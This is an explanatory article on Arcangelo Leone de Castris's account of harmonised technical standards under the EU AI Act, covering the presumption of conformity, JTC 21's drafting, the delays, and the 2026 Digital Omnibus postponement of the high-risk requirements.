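# Arcangelo Leone de Castris on technical standards and the EU AI Act

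## What Leone de Castris has written, and the law it describes

The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of uses of AI. For a larger group, called high-risk AI systems, it sets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight that a company must meet before selling such a system in the EU. The Act states these requirements in broad terms and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write to support an EU law at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

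Arcangelo Leone de Castris is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. He described this reliance on standards in a profile of the EU that the Institute published in August 2025.

### The author and his 2023 survey

Leone de Castris is a Research Manager in the Institute's Public Policy Programme, according to the staff page of the AI Standards Hub, a project that the Institute runs and he helps to develop. According to a November 2025 speaker biography from GRC World Forums, a conference organiser, he also contributes as an expert to the AI Act's standards within JTC 21, the committee that drafts them. He therefore takes part in the process he describes. His involvement is a poor reason to distrust the profile, because anyone can check its main claims against the law, but his neutral description is not an independent judgement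 that the process works.

His earliest text on the subject is *International trends in AI governance*, a July 2023 blog post for the Hub. It reports early findings from a survey of nine jurisdictions: Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, India, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Jurisdictions with a "hard" approach pass binding rules that authorities can enforce on those who build or use AI, while those with a "soft" approach tend to avoid compulsory, top-down rules. Leone de Castris classed Canada, China, the EU and Brazil as hard.

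Those four had less in common than the label suggests. Only Canada and China had enforceable rules in 2023. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions bound only public administration, and a broader bill was still before its parliament. China had rules for private companies on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media), and had just proposed a regulation on generative AI. The EU and Brazil had only drafts, and Brazil's borrowed from the EU's. Leone de Castris himself warned that the division somewhat oversimplifies "a much more nuanced reality", that no country is purely hard or soft, and that countries within one group differ in fundamental ways. He kept the division as a working tool for comparison.

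The EU bears out his warning rather well, since it combines a binding law with standards that companies are free to ignore. The 2023 post's paragraph on the EU covers the draft Act's risk-based design, the ethics guidelines that shaped it and a proposed liability directive, but not standards, which first come up in the 2025 profile. In a 2024 chapter, *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, Leone De Castris and Thomas argued that frameworks from bodies such as the OECD and the G7 are important first steps but do not meet the need for permanent international processes to identify and assess dangerous AI capabilities.

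### The 2025 profile of the EU

The profile belongs to a series in which The Alan Turing Institute covers one jurisdiction at a time. The official record, *AI governance around the world* (2025), is dated 8 August 2025 and describes the method. Every profile follows the same framework, which covers the jurisdiction's aims and principles, its definitions of the relevant technologies, its key policy initiatives, and the main features of its standards system. The profiles draw only on primary sources, such as laws, national strategies, standards initiatives and public investments. Their stated purpose is to give a "descriptive overview".

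In the abstract, Leone de Castris (2025), in *AI Governance around the world*, makes three main claims about the EU.

Leone de Castris writes that the EU takes a "harder" approach than most other jurisdictions because its requirements are legally binding. This fits the 2023 survey, in which five of the eight jurisdictions compared with the EU had soft approaches. The choice of "harder" rather than "hard" is also consistent with his caution about the two categories.

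Leone de Castris also writes that the rules will apply to products and services sold on the European market, and to those that stay off that market but have an impact on people who live in the EU. The first half is right, and Cooley, a law firm, describes the Act as applying globally to businesses that place AI on the EU market. The second half is less precise than the law. Under Article 2, a provider (a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) or a deployer (an organisation that uses one in its work) based outside the EU comes within the Act if someone uses the system's output in the EU, wherever the people affected live. Suppose a Canadian university ranks its applicants with AI, and one applicant lives in Lyon. The university uses the ranking in Canada, so on the wording of Article 2 the Act would probably not reach it. A contractor in India who screens job applications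 with AI for a German employer is in a different position, because the employer uses the results in Germany.

The most important claim here is that standards "are set to play a central role" in the EU's framework. This accurately describes the framework's design. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards similarly describes their function as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Later events gave the claim stronger support. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Its preamble lists the late arrival of standards among the reasons, which suggests that legislators considered standards central to the law.

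The Institute published the profile before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, when the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The three claims in the abstract contain no dates, so the amendments do not invalidate them. Other parts are probably more dated. According to a one-page Bulgarian summary, The Alan Turing Institute's *Управление на изкуствения интелект по света* (2025), the profile covers the EU's voluntary codes, its plan for investment in AI, and the "upcoming steps" for 2025 and 2026. Any timetable for those steps based on the original Act is now wrong for high-risk systems.

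Relying only on primary sources also limits the profile. Laws and strategies can show what the EU has decided and how the parts should fit together, and a fixed framework allows comparison with other jurisdictions on the same points. But official documents mostly record intentions. They are a poor guide to whether the standards will be ready in time, whose interests shape them, or whether following them makes a company's system safer. Those questions need evidence from critics, companies and regulators, most of which the method excludes.

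### The AI Act's risk tiers

The Act's duties grow with the risk a system poses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, depicts the scheme as a four-level pyramid.

| Tier | Legal effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may market or use the system for the banned purpose | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment; since 2 December 2026, realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent |
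| High-risk | The provider may market the system only if it meets set requirements | Ranking job applicants; assessing creditworthiness; a safety component of a medical device |
| Transparency risk | Providers or deployers must disclose that AI is at work | Chatbots; deepfakes |
| Minimal or no risk | Almost no duties | Spam filters |

The Parliament's graphic labels the bottom tier "not regulated". That is nearly true, although providers and deployers of any AI system must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, come under a separate chapter with its own duties. The harmonised standards now in preparation are for the high-risk tier.

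### What makes a system high-risk

A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes, both in Article 6.

The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI system must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product must also be of a kind that needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route, so that a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or the like do not count unless their failure would endanger people. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the tier, while software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger could fall inside it. The Omnibus also stopped the Act from applying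 directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The use route covers systems for purposes that legislators consider sensitive in themselves, whatever the product. Annex III of the Act sets out eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential services, including credit and public benefits
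- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A provider can exempt a system used in one of these areas from the high-risk tier if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgment itself, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

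A provider's duties therefore depend largely on what it says its system is for. Two companies could sell nearly identical software and owe very different duties because one markets it for sorting photographs and the other for identifying suspects.

### The high-risk requirements

Articles 8 to 15 contain the high-risk requirements. Article 8 is the general duty to comply, in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The other seven articles give it content:

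- **Risk management (Article 9):** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks throughout the system's life.
- **Data (Article 10):** training, validation and testing data meet quality criteria, and the provider examines them for bias.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11):** the provider records how the system works and how it complies, in enough detail for authorities to check.
- **Logging (Article 12):** the system automatically records events while it runs.
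- **Information for deployers (Article 13):** the system comes with instructions that let its users interpret the output.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** people can monitor the system effectively, override it and stop it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15):** the system performs consistently and resists errors and attacks.

These articles leave a good deal open. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. Under Article 9, the provider must be able to judge the risk that remains after all precautions to be "acceptable". The Act does not tell a company that builds software for ranking job applicants which error rate is appropriate, on which test, or how large a difference between men and women is tolerable. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, noted that EU legislation commonly outlines its requirements only at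 a high level, and expected standards to guide companies in assessing and reducing risks.

### The product-safety model

This arrangement predates the AI Act. Harmonised standards and the CE mark (the "CE" printed on chargers, toys and much else) are long-established tools of EU product safety, as Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Legislators write the essential requirements into law. The Commission then asks the European standards organisations for technical specifications that would meet those requirements. The manufacturer builds the product and carries out a conformity assessment, alone or with an outside body depending on the product, then applies the CE mark, which lets it sell the product throughout the EU.

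Toy safety is an example of how well this can work. EU law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. A standard defines "small enough" as fitting entirely inside a cylinder of fixed dimensions. Legislators set the goal of preventing small children from choking and left engineers to choose the cylinder's size.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes that division as the model's original idea: the EU institutions make political decisions, and the standards organisations settle "purely technical" matters. The Commission seems to assume that the same holds for AI, since its explanatory memorandum to the AI Act describes standards as "precise technical solutions". This assumption is harder to accept for a law that protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety, because there is no simple physical test for fairness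 in hiring. A more practical difficulty is that the Carnegie Endowment judged AI standards incomplete and immature compared with those of similar industries, and warned that this could make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent.

Leone de Castris calls harmonised standards voluntary, whereas Gornet and Maxwell write that the Act will require providers to test their products against them before applying the CE mark. Leone de Castris is closer to the law. A provider may generally meet the requirements by other means, but it then gives up the presumption of conformity that comes with following a standard.

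## How following a standard becomes evidence of compliance

Companies that adopt the voluntary harmonised standards gain what Leone de Castris calls a "presumption of conformity with specific EU AI Act requirements". Authorities and courts presume that a system that follows a standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone proves otherwise. A standard has this effect only after the Commission approves it, and Article 40 of the Act limits how far the effect goes.

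### From requirement to presumption

The process starts with a requirement in the Act, such as the duty to build automatic logging into a high-risk system. CEN and CENELEC, the two private European standards organisations that accepted the Commission's request for AI standards, turn the requirement into clauses that a company can carry out and an assessor can check. In these clauses, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). To follow the standard, a company has to meet the "shall" clauses but can skip the "should" clauses.

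An annex to the standard, usually called Annex Z, maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the European Commission assesses whether it fulfils the request and matches the Act. The Commission probably does this work itself. In *Standard Setting*, a guide on a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) write that the Commission hires independent consultants to assess some standards but decided to assess the AI Act's standards itself. The Commission also says that it will review the standards, and its officials already attend the drafting meetings as observers. Bisconti and Galisai write that independent consultants scrutinise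 the annex for the Commission, but they may be describing the usual procedure.

If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the presumption begins. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the presumption depends on this step because, in theory, the standards organisations could adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

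A provider that uses its own method must show why that method satisfies the law. If it instead follows a cited standard, it can point to the standard, and the burden of disproving conformity then falls on public authorities. The provider must still carry out the conformity assessment, keep technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. By signing, it assumes responsibility under Article 47 for meeting the requirements.

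### Where the presumption stops

A standard provides no presumption of conformity until it is cited. Leone de Castris's abstract omits this condition, whereas the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, includes it. In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first published standard in support of the Act. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement from the UK's standards body, said the standard would help organisations while "providing presumption of conformity". Publication alone cannot provide that presumption, and Smith notes that citation typically follows months or even years later.

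Once the Commission cites a standard, the presumption of compliance applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A provider whose hiring tool follows a logging standard gets no presumption that it meets the Act's rules on biased data, and the tool may still discriminate even if its logs are perfect. Pouget and colleagues point out that experts drafting a standard sometimes settle a dispute by dropping the contested material, which can leave part of the Commission's request unanswered. The Commission can also restrict part of a standard when it cites it.

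Authorities can also rebut the presumption. Suppose a provider follows every clause of a cited logging standard. An update then makes its tool reject most applicants over 50, and an inspector finds that the logs could never have revealed this. The inspector could argue that the system still breaches the logging duty, but would have to prove it. If the provider had skipped the relevant clause, there would be no presumption on that point to rebut.

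International standards do not by themselves give the presumption of conformity, so a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is not presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management the Act requires, and therefore asked for a new European standard.

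### A CV-screening tool and its logs

Software for ranking job applicants is normally a high-risk AI system, so the logging duty in Article 12 of the Act applies to it. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification systems. For applicant-ranking software, it gives only three purposes that the logs must serve, and the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

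The draft standard prEN 18229-1 is meant to fill this gap. It is the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and covers logging. CEN sent it to its members for comment in May 2026. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrotechnical association VDE, lists the topics on which the draft sets requirements. These topics closely match the Act, as the table shows with hypothetical examples.

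| Duty in the Act | Topic in the draft | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Record events that help identify risks or substantial modifications (Article 12) | Risk management activities to identify the appropriate events | Logging each model update, and any sharp fall in the number of older applicants shortlisted |
| Record events that help the provider monitor the system after sale (Article 12) | Logging capabilities for post-market monitoring | Storing the model version and score for each application |
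| Record events that help the deployer monitor the system in use (Article 12) | Events for deployer monitoring | Recording when a recruiter overrides a ranking |
| Explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs (Article 13) | Content for the instructions for use | A chapter on logs in the employer's manual |

The draft has an international companion, ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*, it sets out common logging capabilities and an information model for the events, for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate split in which the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one places it in the legal framework and adds the mapping annex. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

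The CV tool's provider would therefore gain no presumption by following ISO/IEC 24970 alone, though it might still have to follow parts of it. If a "shall" in a cited European standard makes another document indispensable, complying with the standard includes complying with that document. But if prEN 18229-1 mentions ISO/IEC 24970 only as guidance, the provider can organise its logs differently and keep the presumption.

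A provider that uses a cited standard implements its clauses, keeps evidence that it did so, and names the standard in its documentation. If an authority later questions the choice of events, the provider can answer that it followed a method the Commission has reviewed.

Without a cited standard, the provider has to interpret Article 12 itself. It can use the draft, ISO/IEC 24970 or its own specification, but Smith writes that it must show in its quality management documentation how that specification connects to the Act's requirements. For the CV tool, this means explaining why the logged events are enough to detect risks, monitor the tool after sale and let employers supervise it. A provider that builds to the draft also has to recheck its work when the final text appears. The high-risk requirements will apply to CV-screening tools from 2 December 2027, and a provider without a cited standard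 by then will have to demonstrate compliance this way.

In both cases the provider assesses its own system. Article 43 requires "internal control", with no outside assessor, for every sensitive area except biometrics. Following a cited standard therefore changes the evidence the CV tool's provider needs, but not who examines it before sale.

### The quality management duty

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run, including documentation, resources and staff responsibilities. Even after the standard is cited, it is doubtful that following it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) limits the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), and Article 17 is in Section 3.

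The 2026 amendments touched on this problem without clearly solving it. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a paragraph to Article 40(2), under which the Commission must request standards to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 and with EU product laws. Article 40(1) stayed as it was. (The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carries a note, by that law firm, that the new text might replace some or all of Article 40(2). The official wording is "added", so the old text remains.)

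On the wording of Article 40, the presumption does not reach Article 17. Article 40(1) creates the presumption, and legislators left it unchanged when they amended the paragraph below it. The new paragraph is an instruction to the Commission, and it concerns companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law, which the seller of a CV-screening tool normally does not have to do. A provider could argue that the presumption now reaches Article 17, since legislators would hardly order standards that support a presumption for Section 3 if none could exist. This argument is weaker, but a court might read the two paragraphs together and accept it.

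A provider can still use EN 18286 as a well-organised way to show that it meets Article 17. The standard could also support a presumption of conformity with parts of Articles 8 to 15 if its annex maps clauses to them and the Commission cites it. Until a court or the legislators settle the matter, a careful provider would keep its own evidence that its quality management satisfies the Act.

### Common specifications

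If standards fail to arrive or turn out badly, Article 41 lets the Commission write technical rules itself, which the Act calls common specifications. It may do so only if it has already requested a standard and one of the following has happened:

- no European standards organisation accepted the request
- the standards missed their deadline
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights
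- the standards do not comply with the request

The Official Journal must also contain no citation of a standard that covers the requirements, and the Commission must expect none within a reasonable period. The standards organisations have already missed a deadline, so this last condition is probably the harder one to meet. The Commission would have to conclude that the drafts now in progress will not lead to a citation soon. The Omnibus's preamble lists common specifications among the aids whose "delayed availability" justified postponing the high-risk requirements.

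Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements. But under Article 41, providers that do not follow the specifications must "duly justify" that their technical solutions meet the requirements to a level at least equivalent to them. Article 40 contains no such clause for harmonised standards, so the specifications, which the Commission writes itself, would be somewhat less voluntary than the standards it requests from private organisations.

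Harmonised standards are one of several ways to gain a presumption of compliance. Common specifications also create one. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet one of the data requirements if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting in which it will be used. Certain cybersecurity certificates create a presumption for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European Commission is therefore correct to contrast harmonised standards with codes of practice, but its description of the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards" is too strong.

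### How voluntary the standards are

The Act does not oblige providers to follow harmonised standards. But under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system, such as remote face identification, may assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It may also choose to use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. A provider that has applied the standards only in part or not at all must use a notified body, even if no standards or common specifications exist yet.

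A similar rule applies to some AI in regulated products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can skip the assessment only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's Section 2 requirements.

Gornet and Maxwell argue more broadly that standards become mandatory in practice even where the law leaves a choice. They rely partly on *Fra.bo* (2012), an EU Court of Justice case about a private German body's certification of pipe fittings. They take the case to show that a presumption can make a standard compulsory in effect, because any other proof takes more time and money. The German rules were not harmonised standards, so the case supports their argument only by analogy. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that harmonised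 standards form part of EU law. That establishes the standards' legal importance but doesn't show that they are mandatory, because a rule can be part of the law and still be optional.

Their most direct support is Advocate General Medina's June 2023 opinion to the Court in a case on public access to standards. In Medina's view, the whole system presupposes that everyone uses harmonised standards, and no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of having to prove compliance another way. Medina also saw no realistic alternatives, because the European organisations concentrate on harmonised standards and nobody else has a financial reason to compete with them.

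Pouget and colleagues reply that providers may ignore the standards and interpret the Act themselves, using guides, legal opinions or material from industry alliances. Such material gives no presumption of conformity, but it could be available sooner or suit a particular product better. Smith likewise accepts international standards and even a company's internal specifications as evidence. This weakens Medina's point about alternatives when applied to AI, because international bodies are already writing AI standards such as ISO/IEC 24970.

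"Voluntary" is therefore legally accurate. It is also fairly accurate in practice for the CV-screening tool, since the provider assesses itself either way, but much less accurate for face identification, where declining the standards means paying an outside assessor. The provider's size probably matters too. A large software company can pay lawyers and engineers to build its own case under Article 12, whereas a start-up with ten employees may only be able to afford to follow a cited standard.

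## The Commission's request, the drafting work and the delays

In the profile's abstract, Leone de Castris writes that European standards organisations develop the standards "based on a request by the European Commission". This is correct but could be more specific, because the Commission sent its AI request to only two of the three such organisations that the EU recognises, CEN and CENELEC. The third, ETSI, specialises in telecommunications. The abstract does not mention JTC 21 or the progress of its drafting. When the Alan Turing Institute published the profile in August 2025, CEN and CENELEC had published none of the standards that the Commission had requested. By late October 2026 they had published one.

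### The 2023 request and its replacement

According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, the Commission issued its standardisation request on AI on 22 May 2023. The request, numbered M/593, listed ten subjects:

1. risk management
2. the governance and quality of datasets
3. logging
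4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management
10. conformity assessment

The first eight subjects correspond to the high-risk requirements in Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15. Technical documentation (Article 11) has no separate subject, probably because an annex to the Act already lists its required contents. The last two subjects cover the provider's quality management duty in Article 17 and the conformity assessment in Article 43, which go beyond the high-risk requirements. The Commission wanted standards on all ten subjects by April 2025.

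When CEN and CENELEC began work on the standards in May 2023, the AI Act was still a proposal and its wording could change. The Commission's proposal required providers to analyse the foreseeable risks "associated with" a system, while the final Article 9 specifies risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A risk management standard that satisfied the proposal might therefore not satisfy the final text.

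On 23 June 2025 the European Commission therefore adopted a new request, C(2025) 3871, also numbered M/613, which repealed the 2023 decision and tied the work to the Act as adopted. It also moved the deadline to August 2025, about ten weeks away. That date was unrealistic. Two months earlier, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) had reported that CEN-CENELEC thought the work would probably finish in 2026. The organisations missed the second deadline too.

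### How JTC 21 turns a subject into a standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, almost two years before the request. Its members are national standards bodies, so a company has no seat of its own. An engineer in Munich who wants to influence the risk management standard joins a committee at DIN, the German standards body. That committee agrees on a German position, and German delegates take it to JTC 21. Critics object to the makeup of these delegations. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

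The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat. A factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists five working groups, which cover strategic advice, operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity. The whole committee meets in plenary sessions. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported more than 160 participants at the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, including observers from Canada and Japan. The Commission used that meeting to press for timely delivery.

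A working group writes the draft. CEN and CENELEC then open it to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments in their own countries, submit them and vote. The working group reviews the comments and revises the text. Normally the national bodies then vote again on the finished text, in what is called the formal vote. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The Commission's assessment and the citation in the Official Journal come afterwards.

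The quality management standard, EN 18286, is so far the only AI Act standard to have been cited in the Official Journal. CEN sent the draft to its members for enquiry in October 2025, after more than two years of drafting. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

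### Which standards exist

The table lists the main standards that JTC 21 is preparing for the Act, with their status as of late October 2026. A "pr" before the number marks a draft.

| Standard | Article of the Act | Published by CEN and CENELEC | Cited in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 17 | July 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | 9 | No; draft issued in mid-2026 | No |
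| prEN 18229-1, logging | 12 | No; in enquiry from May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 15 | No; draft issued in mid-2026 | No |
| prEN 18283, managing bias | 10 | No; in development | No |
| prEN 18284, quality and governance of datasets | 10 | No; in development | No |
| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | 15 | No; in development | No |

Citing EN 18286 does not settle whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, because the Commission cannot widen Article 40 by an implementing decision. Providers still had no cited standard for risk management, data, human oversight or accuracy.

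An official 2026 factsheet from Portail Qualité reports that JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. These figures can make progress look better than it is, because the published standards it names include technical reports, which contain no requirements to comply with, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The European Parliament dates the publication of EN 18286 to October 2026, but CEN and CENELEC published it in July, and it was cited in October.

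DIN now marks its June 2026 German edition of the risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), as withdrawn. This doesn't necessarily mean that JTC 21 has abandoned the draft, since a national body can withdraw its own edition for other reasons, such as a newer version. The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), appeared in a Slovenian edition dated July 2026.

### Why the work ran late

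The first deadline allowed 23 months. The average for a European standard is six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission had therefore asked for ten subjects in a young field in less than a third of the usual time. EN 18286 took about three years and two months from the request to publication, which is quick by that measure, yet it came almost fifteen months after the deadline. Much of the "delay" therefore comes from a timetable that few standards could have met. (JTC 21 had done some preparatory work before the request, so the comparison flatters it a little.)

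The legislators had been equally optimistic in setting the Act's own timetable. Under the original text, the high-risk requirements for sensitive uses such as hiring applied from August 2026. If the standards had arrived in April 2025, companies would have had sixteen months to work with them, minus the time the Commission needed to assess them.

JTC 21 also added to its own drafting work. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones, or develop a text jointly with ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. In September 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined joint development for two key standards, including the one on risk management. Writing a separate European text takes longer than adopting an existing one, but JTC 21 had a good reason for its choice, because the international texts approach risk differently.

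### Why international standards were not enough

The Joint Research Centre explained in its 2024 brief that international standards on AI risk mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself and its goals, whereas the Act addresses risks that an AI system poses to other people.

The international guidance on AI risk builds on ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. Article 3 of the AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

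Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. If the company looks only at its own objectives, it might record a small risk, because rejected applicants rarely learn why and seldom sue. It could accept that risk and still follow the international guidance. Under the Act, the company has to ask how likely the software is to harm applicants and how badly, even if the harm never costs the company anything.

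The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards to cover individual AI systems and to be clear and prescriptive enough for compliance to be checked. Certifying an organisation's management process reveals little about its AI systems, because an organisation with excellent policies, training and regular reviews can still sell a system that performs poorly for older applicants.

JTC 21 has responded to the first of these points. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 treats quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It explicitly requires them to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its definition of an interested party covers the people a system affects. The draft makes no other document compulsory, so a company can follow it without using ISO/IEC 42001. For companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001, an annex matches the two standards clause by clause.

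The draft is weaker where it deals with rights in practice. Its annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is "informative", so a company can ignore it and still conform. Although the draft is the first standard to reach the market, it refers readers to JTC 21's risk management standard for an annex explaining what the rights cover, and that standard was still a working draft at the time.

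The Joint Research Centre's demands will be harder to meet in the standards on bias, datasets and accuracy. A management standard can require a company to choose a suitable accuracy measure and write down its reasons. The accuracy standard has to help an assessor decide whether the measure and the result are good enough, both for a CV-ranking tool and for a system that controls a power grid. A single error rate for both would make no sense. If JTC 21 tells each provider to set its own threshold, providers will document their choices better but still won't know what level of accuracy Article 15 requires.

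### Faster drafting and later deadlines

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, tried to speed up the work. ETUC reported that on 30 September they put proposals for new JTC 21 projects on hold, while accepting that there was market demand for some of them. In mid-October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". Small drafting groups would finish the most delayed texts, and a draft that received a positive vote in the public enquiry could be published without a formal vote.

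Dropping the formal vote saves some months, but national bodies no longer approve the text after the enquiry. Under the package, comments that JTC 21 does not resolve are held over until the standard's next version. A national body that supports a draft but has found a flaw in it must either vote against the whole draft or hope for a revision. Some participants also objected that the boards had overridden the usual consensus procedure.

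The one standard published so far, EN 18286, seems not to have used the shortcut, since the catalogue of iTeh, a seller of standards, records that a formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026. The boards had aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Six of the seven in the table were still unpublished in late October, so the boards were very unlikely to meet that target in full.

The legislators moved the law's own deadlines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, changed the dates as follows:

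| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III), such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. Until then, a company selling hiring software could not be sure it would avoid the August deadline.

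In November 2025, the Commission originally proposed that the high-risk requirements start to apply a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Companies can now plan around known dates, but they bear the risk if the standards are delayed again, because the requirements will apply even if the standards are not ready.

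In December 2025 ETUC expected the Omnibus to have no significant effect on JTC 21's work, although postponement could also have reduced the pressure on the committee. That expectation has mostly proved correct so far, since the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity all came out in 2026, after the Commission had proposed the delay.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for the whole standards system, meant to cut the average time a standard takes from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times's summary of the Commission's 6 October statement, the proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system and let companies use interim results of the drafting work to support conformity.

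The proposal is unlikely to help the first AI standards much. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and four years from the 2023 request would in any case end in May 2027, only seven months before the first high-risk date. It could help later standards more, such as revisions of the present drafts. The provision on interim results is the most relevant to AI. If it became law in time, the provider of a hiring tool might get some legal credit for following a mature draft on risk management, where today it gets none.

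### How long companies need

Even a finished standard takes time to put into practice. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations about the AI Act's standards and the difficulties providers expected with them. The interviewees thought implementing a single standard would take about twelve months, and smaller companies expected compliance to cost roughly €100,000 a year or more. Most of that would be staff time. The documents cost much less, with DIN's price for the English draft on risk management starting at €173.40.

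These figures are rough. Twenty-three organisations are too few to represent the European AI industry, and they were estimating the work needed to meet standards that did not yet exist. Companies facing a new law also have an incentive to stress its costs. The researchers disclose their ties to the industry. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. An industry association and a firm that sells help with compliance both benefit if legislators think compliance is slow and expensive.

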